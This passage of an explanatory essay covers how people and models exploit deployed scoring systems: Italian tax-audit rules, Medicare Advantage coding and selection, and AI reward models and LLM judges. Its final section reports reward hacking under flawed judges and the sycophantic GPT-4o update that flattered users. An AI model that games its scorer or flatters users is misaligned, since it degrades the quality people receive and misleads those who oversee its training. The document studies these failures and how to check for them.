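| 480,000 | 380,000 | 390,000 | +10,000 |
| 560,000 | 460,000 | 500,000 | +40,000 |
| 700,000 | 600,000 | 570,000 | −30,000 |

The first owner hides a little less because an audit is now more likely. The second declares exactly the predicted amount to get the lower audit risk. The third already declared more than the predicted amount and can now hide more. Total declared turnover rises by 20,000 euros, but it would fall by 10,000 if there were two owners like the third.

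Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, examined which effect was larger, using almost 26.7 million filings by 4.7 million businesses from 2007 to 2016. (Santoro and Fiorio had studied taxpayers under the same scheme in 2011, but Di Gregorio and colleagues were the first to ask whether disclosing the rule increased the declared tax base.)

In the filings from 2007 to 2010, roughly ten times as many firms as expected declared between 0 and 1% more than their predicted revenue. Owners were almost certainly adjusting their declarations rather than their business, because they learned the prediction only after the year had ended. This bunching just above the prediction was more common in areas with more tax evasion and in trades that sell to the public, where no business customer reports the sale. It was less common among corporations, which have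 to keep stricter accounts.

The main evidence on tax revenue comes from a reform that began in 2011. In one sector after another, the government gave more protection from audits to firms that met their predicted revenue and passed some accounting checks, and promised closer scrutiny of the rest. Di Gregorio and colleagues studied 155 sectors before and after each joined, using sectors that had not yet joined as the comparison group.

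Firms moved their declared revenue towards the predicted figure from both above and below, as in the invented example, but the increases outweighed the decreases. Declared revenue was about 12% higher on average over six years, with the increase growing from 2.4% in the first year to about 20% in the sixth. Declared costs also rose, but gross profit, which is closer to what the state taxes, was still 16.2% higher on average.

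In an earlier version of *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) suggest why firms could not get around the model by inflating their costs. The model predicts higher revenue for a firm with higher costs, so an owner who invents expenses also raises the revenue figure the firm has to meet. Understating costs would lower that figure but also increase taxable profit.

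The size of these effects is uncertain. Before the reform, bunching raised declared revenue by only about 1% of the average, so a 12% rise is surprisingly large. The sixth-year estimate comes only from the sectors that joined first, which may have been growing faster for other reasons. The comparison also includes only firms that filed every year, which were larger and more compliant than the rest.

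The reform also doesn't allow a direct comparison between a public rule and a secret one, because firms already knew their predicted revenue before 2011. Di Gregorio and colleagues address this with a theoretical argument about how average declared revenue changes as the drop in audit risk at the line grows from zero. Under certain conditions, including that audits are rare, each further increase in the drop adds less declared revenue than the one before. So if widening an existing drop still raises declared revenue, creating that drop must have raised it too.

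Di Gregorio and Paradisi also used a model of firms' behaviour to estimate that disclosure raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7%, depending on the audit probability firms would otherwise expect. Both arguments rely on the assumption that, under secrecy, firms expect the same audit risk whatever they declare. Many owners would guess that an unusually low figure attracts attention, so disclosure would raise declared revenue by less.

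Bunching also made the declarations a less reliable benchmark. The authority built its models on past declarations and updated them at least every three years. Suppose the model predicts a turnover of 500,000 euros for a restaurant whose true turnover is 560,000, and the owner declares 500,000. The prediction then looks perfect, and the authority fits the next model to the same false figure. Only an audit would reveal that the prediction was 11% too low.

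Italy replaced the scheme starting with the 2018 tax year. The new one gives each firm a fiscal reliability score from 1 to 10 and, like the 2011 reform, rewards firms that score well.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Who knew what | Cost of changing the data | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Local officials knew the whole formula | Very low for officials who handled the records | Around 3 million people with altered scores |
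| Georgia | Households knew their score and could request another | Hiding or selling animals, and the risk of losing benefits for a year | Additional payments, mostly to households just above one cut-off |
| Indonesia | Households knew the questions but not the formula | Low for hiding a television, high for going without one | A brief fall in reported televisions and none in sales |
| Italy | Firms knew their predicted revenue and the audit rule | More tax for firms that declared more | Higher declared revenue and profit |

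The damage was greatest where the people who knew the rule also controlled the data. An official in Colombia could lower thousands of scores from a desk, with the central government bearing much of the cost, whereas families in Georgia could change only their own records, which an interviewer checked at their homes.

Italy's results differ mainly because firms had to declare more revenue to reach the safe side of the threshold, so the state lost money only on firms that would otherwise have declared even more. In Colombia and Georgia, families gained by appearing poorer, so every successful manipulation cost the government money.

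None of the four studies compared a published formula with a secret one in otherwise identical places. In Colombia the government released the formula everywhere at about the same time, in Indonesia it stayed secret throughout, and in Italy the reform strengthened a rule that firms already knew. In Georgia the researchers could see every input to the score but not the weights, and the bunching appeared anyway. Households didn't need the weights, because they knew which side of the line they were on and could guess that a cow counted against them.

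## Medicare Advantage, where insurers gain from the errors of a cost model

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress, reports on the private plans every March. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026, so a lasting overpayment of 1% would cost about $6 billion a year.

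CMS sets the payments by predicting each member's cost with a model fitted to traditional Medicare patients. The model uses age, sex and similar details, along with the diagnoses recorded the year before. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to record every illness. Medicare Advantage insurers do have a reason, because many diagnoses raise their payments. CMS therefore fits the model to diagnoses collected in one way and applies it to diagnoses collected in another.

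### One more diagnosis

Take an invented man of 73 with diabetes, in a plan that receives $12,000 a year for a member of average risk. The model gives each of his characteristics a weight and adds the weights up. CMS then divides the sum by 1.067, which keeps the average score at 1 as scores rise over time, and takes off the 5.9% that the law requires as a correction for insurers' fuller coding:

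payment = $12,000 × (sum of weights / 1.067) × 0.941

The weights below are for the 2026 model and come from *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF.

| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and morbid obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Morbid obesity | | 0.186 |
| Sum of weights | 0.562 | 0.748 |
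| Payment for the year | $5,948 | $7,916 |

The extra diagnosis is worth $1,968 a year to the insurer, even if the man receives no extra care.

The diagnosis may well be true, but the government can still overpay. Suppose 40 of every 100 such men are obese, and each of them costs $2,000 more than the others. In traditional Medicare, doctors record only 20 of the 40. The model then spreads the cost of the unrecorded 20 over all 80 men without the diagnosis, which adds $500 to the basic prediction for everyone. The diagnosis itself gets a weight of $1,500, the remaining difference. An insurer with 100 identical men that records all 40 cases receives

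100 × $500 + 40 × $1,500 = $110,000

for extra costs of $80,000. Every diagnosis it reported was correct.

Insurers that record fewer diagnoses lose customers to those that record more. In an example from MedPAC, three plans cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month. A plan with an average score of 0.97 gets $15 a month per member to spend on extra benefits such as dental care. If it raises the score to 1.03 by recording more diagnoses, it gets $52. A plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97 gets $49, so in this example a plan gets slightly more by recording extra diagnoses than by earning the top quality rating.

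### Coding intensity and favourable selection

Coding intensity is the tendency to record more diagnoses for the same patient. It is hard to measure because people who choose private plans may differ from those who don't. Geruso and Layton (2020) addressed this problem with county-level data. When someone moves between traditional Medicare and a private plan, the county's average score across both changes only if the move changes that person's score. If a tenth of a county's patients join private plans and the county average rises by 0.6% as a result, their scores have risen by about 6%. According to MedPAC, Geruso and Layton found that scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second.

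Other studies suggest that much of the difference has little to do with patients' health. Meyers and colleagues (2025), in a working paper MedPAC cites, followed patients whose doctor joined a corporate primary care practice. The scores of private-plan members rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but their use of care and their prescription-based scores did not rise. Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. But Oseran and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups using medical records and laboratory results and found that neither condition was more common in private plans. Diabetes was more common, so some of the extra diagnoses do reflect real illness.

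Chart reviews and health risk assessments produce about half of the extra coding. In chart reviews, insurers search members' medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not report. Health risk assessments are questionnaires that members often complete at an annual check-up or at home. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses recorded only through these two practices in a given year brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, or 8% of all payments.

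The second error is favourable selection, a form of selection against the model. People with the same score can have very different costs. If the model predicts $12,000 for two people, and one costs $9,000 and the other $15,000, an insurer gains by enrolling the first. Brown and colleagues (2014) found that private plans enrolled people who cost less than their scores predicted. This can happen without insurers picking these people out, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may not mind a plan's limited choice of hospitals, while someone who sees several specialists may stay in traditional Medicare.

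A gap between payments and costs doesn't prove fraud. Insurers can cause it by recording illnesses more completely than doctors outside their plans do, and patients can cause it by choosing the coverage that suits them. This selection leaves no trace in medical records, so an auditor who checks diagnoses won't find it.

### How the peer comparison works

MedPAC uses data on people who are or were in traditional Medicare to estimate what private-plan members would have cost in that programme. It starts by comparing payments with traditional Medicare's spending on people with the same scores in the same counties, then corrects for selection and coding. The table gives its projections for 2026.

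| | Percentage of traditional Medicare spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at equal scores | −1 | −3 |
| Favourable selection | +11 | +57 |
| Coding, after the 5.9% cut | +4 | +22 |
| Total overpayment | +14 | +76 |

For selection, MedPAC looks at people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It takes their last year before the switch, when no insurer had influenced their diagnoses, and computes

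S = actual spending / (average county spending × risk score)

where the county average is for a person with a score of 1. Suppose that average is $12,000 and a woman has a score of 1.2. The model predicts $14,400, but she costs $11,520, so S is 80%.

Her S would probably have risen later, since people often follow a year of low spending with a more typical one. To allow for this, MedPAC finds people who stayed in traditional Medicare, started with a similar S, and resembled her in how long they lived and whether they also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. If their S rose by 10 percentage points over the following years, MedPAC assigns her an S of 90%. The average for all private-plan members in 2023 was 91%, so the model overpredicted their costs by about 10% (1 / 0.91 ≈ 1.10).

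The method measures only 26% of members directly. Another 39% switched but had too short a record, and 35% joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible. MedPAC assigns these two groups the results of similar switchers, which could overestimate or underestimate selection, though outside evidence suggests an underestimate. One study of about 11,000 people who joined a private plan at 65 found that they had cost 13% less beforehand than comparable people who chose traditional Medicare. Matching on further characteristics, such as race or earlier spending, changes the overall result by less than one percentage point.

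For coding, MedPAC compares two ratios. The first divides the average risk score in private plans by the average in traditional Medicare. The second does the same with scores based only on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether the person lives in an institution, none of which an insurer can change by recording more diagnoses. For members in 2024 who had been in Medicare long enough to have diagnosis-based scores, the calculation was

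(1.186 / 1.028) / (1.004 / 1.005) ≈ 1.154

Scores in private plans were therefore about 15.4% higher than demographics would predict. New members' scores don't use diagnoses, and including them lowers the figure to 14.7%. The statutory cut brings it down to

1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079

or 7.9% too high. (These figures leave out patients with kidney failure, who have a separate model.)

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that people with the same demographics are equally ill in both kinds of Medicare. If private-plan members are sicker, MedPAC counts some real illness as coding, and if they are healthier, it misses some coding. Adding race and the original reason for eligibility, such as disability, changed the estimate by less than one point. This gives the assumption some support but doesn't prove it, because people can differ in health in ways that demographic records don't show.

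MedPAC also checks its total against insurers' own cost projections. If coding and selection had no effect, these projections would imply that private plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would spend on the same people. Correcting for both reduces the implied saving to 18%. Three recent studies found savings of 12% to 16%, much closer to the corrected figure, though two used small, unrepresentative samples and the third left out some types of spending.

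Insurers vary widely around this average. In 2024, the ten largest coded from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. The uniform 5.9% cut underpays an insurer that codes exactly like traditional Medicare by 5.9%, while one that codes 20% higher still gets 13% too much. The tax office had the same problem when it added 10,000 euros to every restaurant's estimate. CMS may impose a larger cut than the law requires but never has. Removing the whole average effect in 2026 would require a 9.3% cut, which would increase the shortfall for insurers that code less.

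### The V28 revision

CMS has tried to reduce the effect of coding by changing the model itself. The latest version, V28, determined a third of each risk score in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. CMS removed some diagnoses that insurers recorded far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare, such as angina, a type of chest pain. It also gave every level of diabetes the same weight, because insurers had reported complications unusually often. An insurer would receive the same payment for the man in the example with or without complications.

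MedPAC calculated 2024 scores under both versions. Before the statutory cut, private-plan scores were about 18% too high under the old model and 9% too high under V28. The next table groups insurers by how far their coding exceeded traditional Medicare's under the old model. It leaves out the few that coded below traditional Medicare's level, for which V28 made little difference.

| Excess under the old model | Reduction under V28 | Share of members |
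|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7.9 points | 9.1% |
| 5 to 10% | 5.0 points | 4.2% |
| 10 to 15% | 5.5 points | 19.3% |
| 15 to 20% | 8.5 points | 30.8% |
| 20 to 25% | 11.5 points | 20.0% |
| Over 25% | 23.3 points | 1.5% |

V28 mostly made larger cuts for insurers that coded more, which a uniform cut cannot do. But its effects on some similar insurers differed widely. Three insurers that were 14.5% to 14.9% too high under the old model were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% too high under V28.

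Both calculations use diagnoses from the same year, so the drop from 18% to 9% comes from the new weights and doesn't show that insurers record fewer diagnoses. Insurers may learn which diagnoses raise payments under V28, as they did with earlier versions. CMS introduced a previous revision between 2014 and 2016, and MedPAC estimates that it lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 points. KFF notes that the effect of coding, net of the statutory cut, was down to 2% in 2016 but reached 10% by 2023.

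In *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, Correa and Patil point to signs that this is happening again. Companies now sell insurers training, coding manuals and AI software designed for V28. This shows that insurers are interested, but not that the products work. In January 2026, CMS expected risk scores to rise by about 2.5% in 2027, according to RISE Health's *CMS releases the 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice*. Scores can rise because members are older or sicker, so the forecast is also weak evidence of adaptation.

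The first year of data, however, suggests that insurers adapted more slowly than MedPAC expected. In its 2025 report, MedPAC assumed that they would adapt quickly and that V28 would lower coding intensity by only 6.9 points in 2024. The actual difference was 8.8 points. One year is too short to rule out later adaptation, especially as the old model still determined two thirds of the scores in 2024.

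### A benchmark that moves

An operator can mistake a revision of the benchmark for a change in behaviour. In March 2025 MedPAC put coding intensity for that year at 16.4%, before the statutory cut. A year later it put the same year at 12.5%:

| | Coding intensity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Estimate published in March 2025 | 16.4% |
| Actual V28 scores for 2024 | −1.8 points |
| Slower growth in recent scores | −1.8 points |
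| Change in method | −0.3 points |
| Estimate published in March 2026 | 12.5% |

The second adjustment is to the trend. MedPAC had assumed that coding intensity under the old model would grow by 1.6 points a year, the average increase from 2019 to 2023. From 2023 to 2024 it grew by only 0.7 points. The longer period included the pandemic, when people's use of care was unusual, but the new trend is based on only one year's change.

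MedPAC projects 10.3% for 2026 by starting from 12.5% in 2025, subtracting 2.9 points for the last stage of V28 and adding 0.7 for another year's growth. The cut reduces that 10.3% to the 4% in the earlier table, so the 3.9-point revision for 2025 was about as large as the whole effect of coding that remains after the cut.

MedPAC also lowered its figure for the total overpayment in 2025, from the 20% it originally projected to 17%. It now projects 14% for 2026, so half of the six-point difference between the original 2025 projection and the 2026 projection comes from the revision. MedPAC has revised earlier years too. Corrections to how it counted members who had died, together with other refinements, lowered its estimates of the effect of selection by 2 to 3 points for each year from 2017 to 2020.

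### The dispute over the size of the overpayment

CMS staff have published a much lower figure for coding. According to KFF, they estimated that if V28 had been in force in 2022, scores would have been only 1.5% to 2.0% too high after the statutory cut, compared with 10% under the model CMS actually used that year.

KFF considers this consistent with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow over time. Before the cut, the staff estimate corresponds to about 8%, and MedPAC projects 10.3% for four years later. The difference implies growth of roughly half a point a year, slightly less than the 0.7 points that MedPAC measured under the old model. The two estimates are therefore fairly consistent on the effect of V28. Neither measures how fast coding intensity grows under V28, which is what matters now. Each further 0.7 points would add almost $4 billion to annual payments.

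The staff estimate also does not cover selection, which accounts for $57 billion of the $76 billion. Even if coding had no effect, MedPAC would still find an overpayment of about 10%.

Another objection is that CMS's spending projections for traditional Medicare include people with only hospital cover, whereas everyone in a private plan must also have cover for doctors' services. Excluding those with only hospital cover raised average spending per person by about 6% in 2023, which could in principle explain almost half of the 14%. MedPAC agrees that CMS should exclude them when it sets payment rates. But when MedPAC repeated its own comparison without them, adjusting for risk scores and county, the results stayed within one percentage point of the original in every year from 2016 to 2023 except the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

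Insurers also argue that lower payments would hurt members. Much of the overpayment pays for extra benefits and lower charges to patients. KFF cites an analysis of the first two years of V28, which found that insurers passed on 17% to 24% of the expected loss in payments to members by cutting benefits or raising their costs. Earlier research had found that they passed on about half. According to MedPAC, the sums available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026 because insurers offered to provide standard care at a lower price. Members of traditional Medicare help pay for these benefits without receiving them, since the overpayment raises everyone's premiums by about $175 a year.

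### Chart reviews in the 2027 payment rule

In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which an insurer has not tied to a particular visit. Together with other changes, this would have held the average payment increase for 2027 to 0.09%, compared with 5.06% for 2026, according to *CMS proposes nearly flat Medicare Advantage payments for 2027* (Becker's Payer Issues). CMS kept the exclusion in its final rule but dropped a plan to update the model with more recent data.

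CMS estimates that the exclusion will lower payments by about 1.5%. Correa and Patil put the saving at $7.12 billion in 2027, based on the proposal. KFF gives reasons to expect a smaller saving. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022, and V28 has already reduced the value of some of the most common ones, such as vascular disease. Insurers can also respond by linking more of their reviews to visits, which would make those diagnoses count again without any change in the patients.

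### Audits of diagnoses

CMS also checks whether medical records support the diagnoses insurers report, but for years it recovered very little money. Its audits of 2007 payments covered 37 contracts with insurers and brought in $13.7 million, because CMS reclaimed money only for the 7,437 members whose records it had examined. It did not audit payments for 2008 through 2010.

A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, for payments from 2018 on. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members whom CMS could audit, and a random sample of 200 shows an average overpayment of $500. CMS would recover $100,000 if it reclaimed money only for the sample, but $25 million if it extrapolated to all 50,000. An insurer that expects to fail an audit therefore has little to lose if CMS reclaims money only for the sample.

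In its audits for 2019, CMS examines only the tenth of each contract's members for whom it predicts the largest reduction in score. For 2018, it also examines members whose diagnoses all came from chart reviews. Targeting these members finds more errors per audit, but because they are not a random sample of all members, their error rate is a poor guide to errors among the other members.

Humana, one of the largest insurers, challenged the 2023 rule because CMS had dropped a planned correction for errors in traditional Medicare's own data. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record diabetes for 100 patients, but only 90 have it, and each of those 90 costs $2,000 extra. The model spreads that cost over all 100 records and gives the diagnosis a weight of $1,800. An insurer with the same 100 records receives $180,000, which is what its 90 real cases cost. If an auditor strikes out the other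 ten diagnoses, the insurer has to repay $18,000 and is underpaid by that amount. An insurer with a higher error rate than traditional Medicare's would be overpaid, but by less than the audit would reclaim.

A federal court struck down the rule on procedural grounds in September 2025, without settling that argument, and CMS appealed. The insurers' trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), argues in a brief in the case that the public never had a chance to comment on CMS's legal reasons for rejecting the correction.

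In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit every contract, and it selected 355 for the 2019 audits, compared with 58 for 2018. Separate audits by the health department's inspector general continue to find errors. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years.

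Federal estimates put overpayments for unsupported diagnoses at roughly $17 billion a year, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*. This figure measures something different from the $22 billion for coding. An obese man's diagnosis can pass an audit and still add to coding intensity, because a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded it. An unsupported diagnosis does not add to coding intensity if it is equally common in both kinds of Medicare. MedPAC says the overlap between the two figures is unknown.

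On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new audit rules as part of a wider plan against fraud. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS estimates the rules would recover an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments. Auditing 200 members in each of 355 contracts and reclaiming $2,000 per member would recover only $142 million, so the estimate presumably relies on extrapolating from the audited members to the whole contract, a power CMS lost in court. The proposal is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

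## When an AI does the scoring

AI developers rely on deployed estimators too. People can't grade every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers use a reward model, which estimates how good people would find an answer. They usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They can also use a language-model judge, like the models that scored the Brazilian practice essays. Some employers and schools use such judges to score job applications and essays. In all these cases, the true value is the grade that careful human graders would give. The one being measured may be another AI system or a person.

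### How training finds a scorer's errors

Developers can use a score to improve a model's answers in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Neither method requires the model to know anything about the scorer or intend to deceive. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of answer, training makes that kind more common.

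*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one question.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer would pass an ordinary check, because it ranks A above B and the model seldom writes C. But C has the highest score and the lowest quality. The next table shows what happens if the developer uses best-of-n sampling with this scorer.

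| Answers per question | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four attempts, the developer usually gets A instead of B, so quality improves. With 100 attempts, C appears at least once in 87% of cases, and it wins whenever it appears.

Some scoring errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, the developer still picks the best one. The developer needs only a correct ranking, like the hospital that calls in its highest-risk patients.

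*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human grades would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the scores from both the small model and the large one.

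The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root and R for the gain in true score, the formulas are

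- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and β measures how quickly the scorer's errors cancel it. In best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at about 150 answers per question and lose the whole gain at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

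The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved true scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its reward-model score and its true score was about the same.

Gao and colleagues show that if a scorer's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. The fall in true quality therefore suggests that the scorer makes larger errors on the answers that optimisation favours.

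The experiment was limited because it used another model as its "truth" rather than human opinion. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), it also did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data. True quality doesn't always rise and then fall when the scorer is flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

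### The same curve with language-model judges

Recent experiments have found the same pattern when a language-model judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric, which lists criteria such as facts the answer should mention. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

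On those questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias toward strictness would explain why the stronger judge's scores are lower, but not why one score falls while the other rises. The stronger judge could still make errors that change as the answers change.

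Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge with a strong one and checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
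|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science questions | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Most of the apparent late progress with the weak judge was therefore false. The strong judge made far fewer such errors, and their share did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

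A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel chose the trained model for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but chose the original for 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% penalised faults. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

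The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had previously got right, and improved on only four. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

An AI judge that does better on a fixed test may be worse for training other models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of creative writing to write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others to answer directly. The benchmark was a larger model trained on readers' votes. The judges that reasoned agreed with the benchmark more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, models trained with the direct judges wrote better.

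In one comparison, the larger model's rating of a writing model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501. With a direct judge of the same size, the rating peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two judges differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference, and a follow-up with another benchmark model was inconclusive. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences, so removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem.

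### Two cases from ChatGPT

Reward errors also reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

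OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers.

The other case is harmless and easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The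 habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward never applied. An operator who audits only the cases the scorer graded would miss such side effects.

### Biases of language-model judges

A bias matters most when the people being measured can easily exploit it, and a preference for longer text would be easy to exploit because anyone can make a text longer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared summaries of news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a clear winner, although it was only about 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove a bias, because a longer summary may contain more useful information.

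*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two explanations by testing both padded answers and answers that were longer because they were complete. Three judges, including Gemini Pro and a Llama model, favoured padding, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

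Yet *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a common test of chatbot answers, with a largest value of 0.010. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that operators can't assume the size or direction of the bias. Operators have to measure it with the judge, instructions and kind of text they will use in practice.

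Judges may also favour text written by the same model. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings. On one set of difficult questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality, since a model may give its own family's answers high marks when they are actually better.

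### Rechecking a judge against people

A judge's agreement with human graders can change when the vendor updates the model, and newer versions may be better. On a set of hard comparisons in *Reliability without Validity*, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

An AI judge's agreement with people can also fall when the judge hasn't changed, because training changes the texts the judge grades. Raychev and colleagues found that their benchmark model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of existing pairs of stories, but they caution that this doesn't show it is reliable on stories written by a newly trained model. An operator therefore needs fresh human grades for a random sample of recent texts. If human and AI grades for a single essay typically differ by 10 points out of 100, having people grade 100 essays gives the average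 gap to within about 2 points. The operator should also compare the gap for short and long essays, since a length bias can leave the average unchanged.

Developers often use a stronger judge for regular checks and people for occasional ones. Yang and colleagues say their stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford to use it every 20 steps but not for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts at about 80 on a 100-point measure, similar to how well experts agreed with each other on comparable tests. But they don't rule out that the panel shares blind spots with the judges it checks.

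Human grading costs far more than AI grading, but a small random check by humans costs much less than a tax audit. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) collected 4,160 picture captions. Grading them with AI cost $11.67. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each grading them and cost $6,480 in total, or about $1.56 per caption. At that price, a random check of 100 captions costs $156, while the tax office pays 2,000 euros to audit one restaurant.

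### When people expect an AI to assess them

People adapt to an AI assessor even if they know nothing about how it works. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human assessor.

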